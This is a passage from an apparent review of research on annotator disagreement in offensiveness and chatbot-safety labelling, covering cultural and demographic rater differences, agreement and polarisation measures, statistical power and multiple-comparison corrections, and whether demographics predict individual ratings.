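Annotators who don't understand a comment may guess, which should lower agreement within their region. Agreement, measured by a coefficient similar to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.09 in the Sinosphere and 0.14 in both sub-Saharan Africa and North America. Poor comprehension could therefore account for some of the Sinosphere's results, but it is a less convincing explanation for sub-Saharan Africa's. A short reading test on the comments would be better evidence of comprehension than self-reported fluency.

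Letting people rate texts in their own language avoids this problem, but it also changes the wording they rate. *XDecideBench* (2026) compares labels for 200 English texts with labels for their counterparts in each of 37 other language versions. Three local annotators rated every text. On a five-level toxicity scale, the label matched the English one in 46% of cases and differed by at least two levels in 17%. Translation, local norms and the small panels could each have contributed to the mismatches, so these figures do not measure cultural difference alone.

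Differences in how annotators were recruited can also be mistaken for cultural differences. Lee and colleagues recruited their Australian, British and South African annotators on Prolific, their Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk and their Singaporeans on Tictag. Singapore's unusual labels could therefore partly reflect who uses Tictag. Platform cannot explain all the results, since the American and British panels agreed more than random panels did despite coming from different platforms. But the groups also differed in age, with 73% of the South Africans in their twenties compared with 3% of the Americans.

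The instructions may also have exaggerated national differences. Annotators were told to consider how people of their nationality would see each post, so some answers are guesses about compatriots' views. In D3CODE, the Chinese participants gave unusually low ratings. More than two-thirds of them were aged 30 to 50, a far larger share than elsewhere. The regional differences remained when the team left China out.

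### Whose ratings datasets and models resemble

If people in different countries rate text differently, existing labels may match the views of some countries better than others. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries, who re-rated 300 examples from each of two datasets, one about hate speech and the other about whether actions are socially acceptable. The team averaged each group's ratings and correlated the averages with the original labels and with the outputs of several models.

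One study concluded that datasets and models align best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. For hate speech, the original labels correlated at 0.70 with ratings from people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, compared with 0.32 to 0.47 for the other eight cultural groups.

Much of that gap probably comes from unequal numbers of ratings, as in the comparison by Pei and Jurgens. The English-speaking group supplied about 13 ratings per example, while most other groups supplied about one or fewer. A rough calculation based on agreement within the English-speaking group suggests that a single rater from that group would correlate with the labels at only about 0.47.

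Having fewer ratings from non-native speakers of English probably explains only part of the gap between them and native speakers. The correlation was 0.70 for native speakers and 0.46 for non-native speakers. With as few ratings as the non-native group supplied, native speakers would still be expected to reach about 0.62. The remaining difference could reflect culture, comprehension or both.

The social acceptability labels show less of a Western tilt. They correlated at 0.76 with the English-speaking group and 0.75 with people from "Confucian" countries, which include China and Japan.

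Later checks disagree about which countries' or regions' labels automated tools match best. Davani and colleagues compared scores from Perspective, a toxicity scorer, with the majority votes of similarly sized panels in eight regions. The scores matched Latin American and Arab votes best and those from Oceania (Australia and New Zealand) and the Sinosphere worst, so such tools do not always favour English-speaking countries. However, GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels in CREHate and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. The gap remained on posts where all five annotators within a country agreed (95% and 87%).

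In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) examined about 220,000 ratings from five datasets of offensive language. They found that demographic traits affected how well models matched people, but the effects varied between datasets. Text difficulty, annotator sensitivity and agreement within a group explained more than these traits did. A claim that a model favours one country's views therefore needs support from several datasets and from panels of equal size.

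### Grouping raters by cultural values

Countries are a crude way to divide people, and few datasets have enough raters from each one. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) instead groups raters using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two scales based on the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. The map also groups countries into zones, which do not always follow geography. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

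The team found eight datasets with enough information about their raters. For graded ratings, their full model was

rating = β₀ + zone + demographics + u + v + ε

where β₀ is a baseline, u is the rater's general strictness, v is the item's general severity and ε is the remaining error. Including u prevents a few strict people from passing for a cultural difference. Adding the zone significantly improved predictions in six of the eight datasets, even after accounting for traits such as age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity.

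One exception was DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited its 637 raters evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The raters lived in the UK or the US but were born in about 50 countries. Zones predicted their ratings when used alone but did not significantly improve a model that already included demographics (p = 0.58), probably because ethnicity and country of birth overlap.

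Saakyan and colleagues inferred raters' values from their countries instead of measuring them, using the country of birth or longest residence where possible. An appendix compares zones with the countries' scores on the two value scales. The table shows the change in AIC, a measure of fit that penalises complexity, relative to a model with no cultural information. Lower is better, and the last column gives the best of four ways of using the scores.

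| Dataset | Zones | Value scores |
|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | −195.9 | −120.0 |
| Severity (harmful topics) | −41.7 | −46.4 |
| CulturalFrames (stereotypes in images) | −41.6 | −29.9 |
| DIVE | −7.5 | −14.0 |
| PRISM (chatbot conversations) | −7.3 | 1.8 |
| DICES-990 | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| CREHate | 0.4 | −9.1 |
| NLPositionality | 4.4 | −2.2 |

Neither method is consistently better, and the comparison does not show that values predict ratings better than nationality does. In DIVE, zones based on nationality made the fit worse, while zones based on country of birth improved it. This suggests that country of birth is a better guide to someone's background than nationality, but both versions infer people's values from a country.

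D3CODE allows a more direct test because its participants answered questions about their own values. These values help to explain differences between people in the same country, as someone who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The estimate for a country's average care score was larger, at 0.27, but it was imprecise because the study covered only 21 countries, and it was not statistically significant.

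Moral values work less well for grouping participants. The team sorted participants into six clusters with similar moral values and checked whether members agreed more with each other than with outsiders. This was clearly true of only one cluster, compared with six of the eight regions, although that cluster was more cohesive than any region. On this evidence, a developer who can recruit by region has little reason to use moral clusters instead, though also recording values would help to explain disagreement within each region.

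Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many harmful items a culturally narrow panel would miss. They divided the map into quarters and looked for items that raters from exactly one quarter would probably consider unsafe. These made up about 11% of the items in both D3CODE and CREHate. In one, a commenter called the Catholic Church disgusting and asked when it would "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found the comment offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

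Small panels probably inflate the 11%. Suppose half of the people in every country consider an item unsafe, and two quarters supply five raters each. The study's rule would mark the item as culturally sensitive by chance about 30% of the time. The overall share falls to about 3% with a stricter threshold. Randomly reassigning raters to quarters, as Lee and colleagues did with countries, would show how many of these items reflect a real cultural difference.

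## Testing whether groups of annotators differ

Reassigning raters to groups at random shows how large a gap between groups can arise by chance alone. A single agreement figure for a whole dataset, such as Krippendorff's alpha, can't show whether groups differ, because it stays the same however researchers divide the raters. In this invented example, three raters under 30 and three over 50 judge four texts. "Yes" means that the rater flags the text.

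| Rater | Age | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 30 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Under 30 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Under 30 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Over 50 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Over 50 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | Over 50 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Six raters form 15 pairs, which gives 60 comparisons over the four texts. Of these, 26 match, so overall agreement is 43%. All the younger raters flagged text 1 and all the older ones flagged text 4, but the overall agreement doesn't show this difference. The average flag rates don't show it either, because each age group flagged half of the time.

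### Agreement within and across groups

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *GRASP*, proposed measuring agreement inside a group and agreement between its members and everyone else, then dividing one by the other:

GAI = C_I / C_X

C_I is agreement within the group, C_X is agreement across groups, and GAI stands for "group association index". A ratio near 1 means membership makes little difference. Members agree with each other more than with outsiders when the ratio is above 1, and less when it is below 1.

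By simple percentage agreement, the younger raters match each other in 8 of 12 comparisons (67%) and match the older raters in 10 of 36 (28%), a ratio of 2.4. If the researchers had instead divided the raters by home town, with raters 1, 4 and 6 in one group, agreement would have been 33% within that group and 50% across groups, a ratio of 0.67. Overall agreement is 43% with either grouping.

To check whether the ratio of 2.4 could be due to chance, the researchers use a permutation test, as Biester and colleagues did for gender. They shuffle the ages among the six raters but keep each person's ratings together. Three of the six can be labelled "younger" in only 20 ways. Two of these, the real grouping and the one with the age groups swapped, give a ratio of 2.4, so p is 2/20, or 0.10.

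The test treats raters, not individual ratings, as the independent units. This avoids the problem in Pei and Jurgens's regressions, where a few strict raters could make a group difference look certain. It also means that, with three raters in each group, the p-value could not fall below 1/20, however many texts they judged.

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the method to the 104 reliable raters in DICES-350, the set of chatbot conversations that every rater judged for safety. They measured agreement within groups with alpha and agreement between groups with a corresponding coefficient. The table shows some of the results.

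| Group | Raters | Within group | Across groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Grouping raters by age or gender alone gave no significant results, but five combinations of race and gender had ratios significantly different from 1. White men agreed with each other unusually often and chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". White women agreed with each other less than with other people. The ratio for white raters as a whole does not show this difference. However, the groups with the highest and lowest ratios in the table contain only nine people each.

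A high ratio can also come from careful labelling rather than shared opinions. Suppose men and women have the same views but women click the wrong button more often. Women would then agree less with each other than men do, and agreement between men and women would be roughly the geometric mean of the two within-group figures. For DICES-350 that mean is 0.173, and the actual agreement between men and women is 0.175. The gap between the men's and women's ratios is therefore about what a difference in consistency alone would produce.

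The ratio also exaggerates group differences when agreement across groups is close to zero. In D3CODE, a dataset of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries, people over 50 from the Sinosphere had the highest ratio, 2.23. Yet they agreed with each other less (0.137) than Western Europeans aged 18 to 30 did (0.177), whose ratio was 1.40. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest using the highest ratio among a trait's subgroups to decide which traits matter most in recruitment. This could favour traits that divide people into many small groups, because small groups produce extreme ratios more often.

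### Separating raters, texts and groups

Agreement ratios don't show which group flags more. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) estimates how groups differ in this with multilevel models of both parts of DICES, which together have 1,340 conversations and 252 reliable raters. The models include a term for each rater's strictness and one for each conversation's severity, as does the model that Saakyan and colleagues later applied to cultural zones. The simpler version adds separate effects for race, gender, age and education. The "intersectional" version also lets the effect of race depend on the other traits.

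The models are Bayesian, so they produce a range of plausible values for each effect, weighted by probability. Homan and colleagues report the probability that an effect has the direction they estimated and the probability that it is large enough to matter. For the gender gap on its own, these probabilities were 89% and 83%. They found no clear difference by race alone, apart from a mixed category of seven people.

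Combining traits gave different results. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to choose an answer other than "safe". East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to choose "unsafe". A single category for Asian raters would average over these opposite tendencies. If the nine Asian women in DICES-350 include people of both backgrounds, these tendencies could also explain why they agreed so little with each other.

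Adding the combined effects improved the model's predictions only slightly. A standard measure of predictive fit rose from −47,374 to −47,349, and Homan and colleagues say the two versions have roughly the same predictive power. Some individual estimates are also very uncertain. Indigenous raters without education beyond high school were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as white raters to report content as unsafe, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71. The dataset has only ten Indigenous raters in total.

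The result for age needs clarification before anyone relies on it. The results section reports that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, with near certainty about the direction of the difference, but the discussion describes younger raters as more likely to choose "unsafe".

### Measuring polarisation

Agreement coefficients do not distinguish raters who are spread along a scale from raters who form two camps. Normalised distance from unimodality, or nDFU, measures how far a set of ratings has more than one peak. Starting from the tallest bar of a histogram and moving outwards in both directions, the researcher looks for the largest rise from one bar to the next:

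nDFU = largest rise / height of the tallest bar

If 20 people use a five-point scale and the counts are 2, 4, 8, 4 and 2, the counts only fall on either side of the peak, so nDFU is 0. If the counts are 8, 2, 2, 2 and 6, the largest rise moving away from the peak is from 2 to 6, so nDFU is 4/8, or 0.5. The maximum is 1. On a yes-or-no question nDFU is always 0, because two counts can't have a dip between them.

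Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, used nDFU to test whether a group accounts for the polarisation of a dataset. For each polarised comment, they calculate nDFU among the group's own ratings. They then divide the comment's raters at random into groups of the same sizes and calculate the average nDFU of these random groups. After averaging over comments, they combine the results into a score called "apunim":

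apunim = (P_g − P_r) / (1 − P_r)

P_g is the average polarisation within the real group, and P_r is the average within random groups. If gender explains a split, women should be less polarised among themselves than a random set of raters. In the paper's simulated example, nDFU is 0.62 for everyone, 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men. If random groups averaged 0.50, the women's score would be (0.10 − 0.50) / 0.50 = −0.8.

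The paper's explanation of positive and negative scores is the reverse of what this formula gives. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos say a positive score means that a group fundamentally disagrees with others, and a negative score means that its members disagree among themselves. The score of 0.21 they report for African American annotators in the survey data from Kumar and colleagues could therefore mean either that these annotators shared a distinct view or that they were unusually divided.

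The data raise further doubts. The highest score, 0.53 for transgender annotators, comes from only 31 ratings. For DICES-350, the team used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded for poor work. The score for the oldest raters in DICES-990 is −0.046 in one table and 0.019 in another.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also searched for polarisation that no grouping of raters could explain. For each comment, they looked at possible groups of at least three raters and recorded the lowest nDFU among them. In the two datasets with about five or six raters per comment, some comments stayed polarised in every group. In DICES, every conversation had at least one group with no polarisation (an nDFU of 0). They suggest that datasets with few raters per comment may lack raters from some unrecorded group whose views would explain the split.

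Arithmetic accounts for much of this contrast. Any three people who give the same answer have an nDFU of 0. DICES has at least 69 raters and three possible answers, so at least 23 raters must give the same answer, and the search cannot fail. The search can fail with five raters on a five-point scale. If they answer 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, no group of three or more has an nDFU below 0.5, because the unused points on the scale look like dips between peaks. The result is a good reason not to measure polarisation with five raters, but it provides little evidence about hidden groups.

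Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also conclude that 20 annotators per comment are enough. They drew random samples of raters and found that the polarisation scores became steadier as the samples grew, with little improvement after about 20. Only DICES has enough raters per item to test this, and they acknowledge that the figure may not apply elsewhere. The figure is also based on how steady the score is, not on how likely a study is to detect a difference between groups. A panel of 20 split evenly among four racial groups has only five people in each.

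### How many raters a comparison needs

Power is the chance that a study detects a real difference of a given size. To compare how often two groups flag one text, the approximate number of raters needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average flag rate and d is the gap between the groups. The value 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 0.05, and 0.84 sets power at 80%. With a flag rate near 40% and a gap of 17 percentage points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 0.24 / 0.0289, or about 130 per group. DICES-350 has 21 to 25 reliable raters in each of its four largest racial groups. With 24 per group, the gap on a single conversation would have to be about 40 points.

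Pooling many texts lowers the number of raters, but only up to a point, because each person's strictness affects all of their ratings. If each rater judges m texts and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of r, the formula for n gains a factor of

(1 + (m − 1)r) / m

The next table assumes that r is 0.2, that both groups judge the same texts and that the gap is the same on every text.

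| Texts per rater | Raters per group, 17-point gap | Raters per group, 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 1,505 |
| 10 | 36 | 421 |
| 50 | 28 | 325 |
| 350 | 26 | 305 |

Going from one text to ten cuts the requirement by almost three-quarters, but going from 50 to 350 hardly changes it. Extra texts reduce the random error in each person's average but do not add people. Under these assumptions, DICES-350 could detect an average gap of about 17 points between two racial groups but would usually miss a gap of 5 points.

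Real gaps are rarely the same on every text. In the example with six raters, the younger group's flag rate is 100 percentage points higher on text 1 and 100 points lower on text 4, so the pooled gap is zero. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos show the same problem in a simulation where men and women disagree about which of two comments is toxic. Each gender has a clear shared view of each comment, but combining the two comments' ratings makes both genders look internally divided. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore calculate polarisation for each comment and then average the results.

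Researchers can also pool only texts where they expect the gap to be in the same direction, such as insults aimed at one group, provided they choose these texts before looking at the ratings. A multilevel model can instead include a term that lets a group's effect vary from text to text. Homan and colleagues describe such a term but leave it out of the models they report, so a racial difference that changed direction between conversations could still cancel out.

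### False positives

If no groups differ, a study that makes 20 independent comparisons at a threshold of 0.05 has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The paper by Homan and colleagues opens with a conversation about looking for a "lynching tree", which 70% of 23 Black raters but 36% of 25 white raters called unsafe. A simple test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.02. If race made no difference to the ratings of any of the 350 conversations, about seven would still, on average, have a p-value that low by chance. The history of lynching is a good reason to expect a real difference here, but the test alone would not establish one for a conversation chosen after the results were known.

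Two common corrections for multiple comparisons can give different results. If five comparisons give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.300, four are significant at the 0.05 level without correction. Holm's method, which Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use, limits the chance of even one false positive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold, which leaves two significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which GRASP uses, limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/5 and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant, which leaves three.

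Corrections to p-values work only if the original p-values are right. GRASP's published formula counts the shuffles that are more extreme than the real result, in whichever direction that result lies. Even if a group doesn't differ, its result can fall in the top 5% or the bottom 5% of shuffles, so a threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive about 10% of the time.

Correcting for multiple tests weakens some of the GRASP results. For single traits in DICES-350, four of 30 tests were significant before correction, when about three would be expected by chance, and none were significant afterward. Of the 13 significant results listed for combinations of race and gender, the ratio for white men and the agreement of Latine women with everyone else were the only two that remained significant. In D3CODE, 19 of 42 single-trait tests were significant before correction and 13 remained so, mostly for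 regions. The evidence for regional differences in offensiveness ratings is therefore much stronger than that for effects of race and gender on safety ratings.

The apunim test has a different weakness. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found a permutation test too slow, so they used a t-test on 100 random groupings. As they describe it, the test compares the real score with the average of the random scores. Adding more groupings makes the estimate of that average more precise, so a score well within the range expected by chance could still count as significant.

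Some researchers think multilevel models solve the problem of multiple comparisons, because these models can pull extreme estimates for small groups towards the average. *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* warns that this protection depends on assumptions that are likely to fail. Homan and colleagues' model provides little of this protection anyway, because it pulls in the estimates for individual raters and conversations but treats combinations of traits as ordinary effects and allows them a wide range of values. Their probabilities can also sound more certain than they are. For example, the effect of education among Indigenous raters is "94% likely to exist", which corresponds roughly to a p-value of 0.12.

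### More texts or more raters

Recent studies of annotation budgets examine whether to collect ratings of more texts or more ratings of each text. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated two AI models, one slightly worse at matching human ratings, and tested which budgets were enough to detect the difference. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to detect it on at least one measure of performance, almost always with more than ten raters per text. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that the best split depends on the measure. More texts help when researchers compare a model with the majority label, while more raters per text help when they compare it with the full range of human answers.

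Other work supports both collecting more ratings per text and covering more texts. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that collecting as many as 100 ratings per text can give more reproducible results than spreading the same budget over more texts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings of AI systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents. These results are compatible because ranking systems by average score does not require a precise estimate of opinion on any one document.

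These budgets may be too low when the same people rate many texts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations that drew ratings separately for each text with simulations that tracked raters across texts. In the data from Kumar and colleagues, tracking raters increased the budget needed to compare two models' accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500. In DICES-350, it raised the p-value for accuracy with 5,000 ratings from 0.019 to 0.045. The paper leaves differences between demographic groups to future work, so we can't tell from these budgets how many ratings a comparison of groups needs.

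The power formula gives a rough estimate of the average gap between two groups that 2,800 ratings could detect. If 28 people in each group judged 50 texts each, a researcher could detect a gap of 17 points. If 140 people in each group judged ten texts each, the researcher could detect a gap of about 9 points. Homan and colleagues similarly advise giving each rater fewer texts when money is short, so that each text has more raters. However, recruiting and screening more people costs extra, and raters who share few texts provide fewer direct comparisons for a method such as GRASP.

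Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest first having a broad pool of people all rate the same small set of texts, then using the results to decide which groups to recruit for the main dataset. The ratings in the main dataset would also allow an independent test of any group difference found in the first set.

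## How much of the disagreement demographics explain

Two groups of annotators can differ clearly on average even when knowing someone's group barely helps to predict that person's ratings. Suppose 48.5% of one group would flag a text as offensive, compared with 31.5% of another. A large enough study would easily detect that gap, but assuming that any given member of the first group would flag the text would be wrong 51.5% of the time. Social scientists use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a person's view from a group average.

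Researchers disagree about how well annotators' demographics indicate their perspectives. Some have found that giving a model annotators' demographic traits does not improve its predictions of their ratings, while others report clear gains. The two sides have often tried to predict different things: one person's rating, a group's average, or the amount of disagreement about a text.

### Shares of variation

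Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in ten sets of ratings could be explained by the annotators' recorded traits. These were mainly demographic, but some datasets also covered attitudes or habits. Their regression included a term for each text. The first two columns of the table come from their results. Annotators' traits can't explain why one text is worse than another, so the last column gives the traits' share of the variation left after removing the text's share.

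| Ratings | Traits, share of all variation | Text, share of all variation | Traits, share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | 10.6% | 24.3% | 14% |
| Social acceptability (US workers) | 9.7% | 33.5% | 15% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 11% |
| Toxicity (*Annotators with Attitudes*) | 4.5% | 56.6% | 10% |
| Sentiment | 3.6% | 29.3% | 5% |
| Social bias | 3.1% | 72.7% | 11% |
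| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | 2.9% | 29.0% | 4% |
| Toxicity (NLPositionality) | 1.7% | 41.5% | 3% |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 1.4% | 44.0% | 3% |
| Social acceptability (NLPositionality) | 0.5% | 50.8% | 1% |

Even by the more generous measure, the traits leave at least 85% of the variation unexplained. The same method explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, so personal traits can strongly predict some choices. The figures for annotation may be somewhat too low, because the regression assumes that a trait has the same effect on every text and ignores combinations of traits.

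Much of the unexplained variation may also be impossible to explain with any trait, because people contradict themselves. On the disputed tweets in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, annotators differed from their own earlier answer 25.6% of the time and from another person's 31.7% of the time. For yes-or-no ratings, dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of variation that comes from inconsistency, here about 81%. Perfect knowledge of every annotator could then explain only the other 19%. This is a rough estimate from a small study, but it shows why demographics shouldn't be expected to explain all of the variation.

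Demographics can explain a small share of the variation in labels and still make a large difference on particular texts. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in its model of sexism labels to differences between tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. But in the same model, the odds of labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for white annotators. At that ratio, if white annotators flag a borderline tweet half of the time, Black annotators flag it 85% of the time. If white annotators flag a tweet 1% of the time, Black annotators flag it only 5% of the time, so a dataset made up mostly of clear cases shows little of the gap.

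### Predicting one person's ratings

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help a model predict individual annotators' ratings. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people from the survey by Kumar and colleagues. They started with a model that had one shared part to process the text and a separate output layer for each annotator. They then added a layer for each demographic group, testing gender, age, education and sexual orientation one at a time. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random.

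The real demographic groups did not significantly improve on the starting model or the random groups. For most groups, the random version had the highest average score. This was a demanding test because the starting model had already learned from each annotator's own ratings, and knowing someone's age and gender adds little after that. The result does not show whether demographics help predict ratings from annotators the model has not seen.

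Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The ratings covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and sentiment. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the annotator, or both.

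For annotators whose ratings were in the training data, demographics slightly improved the model's predictions of how they would rate new texts. Annotator ID numbers improved the predictions much more, and adding demographics to the ID numbers brought no further gain. For annotators who were not in the training data, demographics made almost no difference.

The team then found that demographics had helped with familiar annotators because the model had mostly learned to recognise individuals. In the offensiveness data, 17 annotators were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black non-binary person aged 18 to 24 with a high school education, so those four traits were enough to identify that person. Across the five tasks, the gains were largest for people with unique combinations of traits, and there was no consistent gain for people with common ones.

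The model's failure on annotators it wasn't trained on is good evidence that these four traits are weak predictors, but its training data covered few people. For this test, it was trained on 183 annotators for offensiveness and only 86 for safety. A model trained on only a handful of people from each group can't reliably separate the group's tendency from its members' individual habits.

In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) use the same toxicity survey and the hate speech data from Kennedy and colleagues to dispute the 2023 result. They argue that about 20 ratings per person are too few to train a separate output layer for each annotator, and that traits should be combined instead of tested one at a time. Their model learns a numerical profile from all of an annotator's traits and is trained to give more similar profiles to annotators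 who agree. On the hate speech data, it reached an F1 score of 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a model that used only the text.

Most of that gain depends on the program used to turn text into numbers. With two other common programs, BERT and RoBERTa, the text-only model scored about 0.70 on hate speech and the new model about 0.71. On toxicity, the gains with these programs were still 0.03 to 0.04. However, the text-only model was at a disadvantage because it was trained on majority labels but tested on individual ratings. Nearly all the annotators in the hate speech test had also rated training texts, so combinations of traits could again have identified individual annotators. The study therefore does not overturn the finding about annotators who were absent from the training data.

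Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, used different annotators for the training and test data. They randomly split Kennedy and colleagues' hate speech ratings 1,400 times and measured how much demographics improved predictions each time. The gains were larger when annotators had mostly agreed on the training texts but disagreed on the test texts. That makes sense, since consistent training labels are easier to learn from, and there is little for demographics to explain when everybody agrees.

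Giving a model annotators' demographics improves its predictions only slightly, if at all, for annotators it has not seen. In a favourable case, demographics raised the AUC from 64.7 to 66.0. AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hateful rating than to a randomly chosen non-hateful one, so 50 is no better than guessing. Shuffling the demographics among annotators gave an AUC of 64.5, which suggests that the real traits carried some information. In another case, demographics brought no gain.

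### Predicting which texts divide people

Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, tried to predict how much annotators would disagree about a text, measured as the share who did not choose the majority label. On social media posts with three annotators each, a model that used only the text scored an F1 of 66.0. Adding one annotator's demographics at a time raised the F1 to 85.6. This is the largest improvement in this dispute that does not depend on an unusually weak comparison model.

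But adding the demographics of all three annotators at once left the score at about 65. Disagreement depends on all three people, so their traits should be at least as informative as one person's. The difference probably comes from how the team prepared the data. Supplying one annotator at a time turns each post into three training examples with the same correct answer, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition may have contributed to the improvement. If copies of a post also appeared in both the training and test data, the model could have remembered the answer. Repeating each post three times with shuffled demographics would show how much of the improvement comes from the real traits.

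### Baseline, shift and residual

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They divide each rating into three parts:

rating = baseline + demographic shift + residual

The baseline is the share of a broad public that would find the text offensive. The demographic shift is how much people with the annotator's traits tend to differ from the baseline for that text. The residual is the rest of the rating, including the effects of personal taste, unrecorded experience and error, and it averages zero.

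They then estimated how much of the variation in people's ratings of the same text each trait explains. After they corrected for chance differences between small groups, no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in D3CODE, 1.7% in DICES or 2.6% in POPQUORN. Two people from the same group also agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

These figures look negligible, but a little arithmetic shows that they are not. Suppose 40% of people flag a text and the public consists of two groups of equal size. A yes-or-no rating with probability p has variance p(1 − p), here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the groups' flag rates differ by d, each lies d/2 from the average, so the variance between groups is (d/2)². When group membership explains 3% of the variation,

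(d/2)² = 0.03 × 0.24 = 0.0072

This makes d/2 about 0.085 and d about 0.17, so one group flags the text 31.5% of the time and the other 48.5%, the same rates as in the ecological fallacy example. Under the same assumptions, 1.7% corresponds to a gap of 13 points and 6.2% to a gap of 24.

The gap hardly helps to predict an individual's label. Most members of both groups would leave the text unflagged, so "not offensive" is the best guess for everyone, and knowing a person's group doesn't raise its accuracy above 60%. Two members of the same group agree 53.4% of the time, and two members of different groups agree 50.6% of the time. This difference of about 3 points is close to the largest one Wang and colleagues found, so their low figure for agreement is compatible with a gap of 17 points.

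The average of many people's labels is easier to predict than one person's label because the residuals partly cancel. If the residuals are independent and each has variance σ², their average over n people has variance σ²/n. In the example, σ² is 0.24 − 0.0072 = 0.2328. The table shows the expected squared error when predicting the flag rate of n people from one group.

| People in the average | Error ignoring the group | Error knowing the group | Reduction |
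|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2400 | 0.2328 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.0305 | 0.0233 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.0095 | 0.0023 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.0074 | 0.0002 | 97% |

The group gap is 17 points in every row, but averaging makes it easier to see by reducing the random variation around it. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, because knowing demographics helps little in predicting one person's labels but a good deal in predicting the average of a large group. The calculation assumes that residuals are independent. When raters share working conditions, their residuals are correlated, and the error falls more slowly than calculated.

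### Gains for groups and populations

Wang and colleagues tested this pattern with nine language models that they gave only instructions and four that they also trained. One version of each model received only the text, another also received the annotator's demographic profile, and a third had to write out how the profile might affect the rating. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on offensive ratings and the accuracy on non-offensive ratings, and guessing would score 0.5. Lower squared error is better.

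| Prediction | Text only | With profile | With profile and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, instructed models: balanced accuracy | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Individuals, trained models: balanced accuracy | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
| Groups, instructed models: squared error | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Groups, trained models: squared error | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Whole population, instructed models: squared error | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
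| Whole population, trained models: squared error | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

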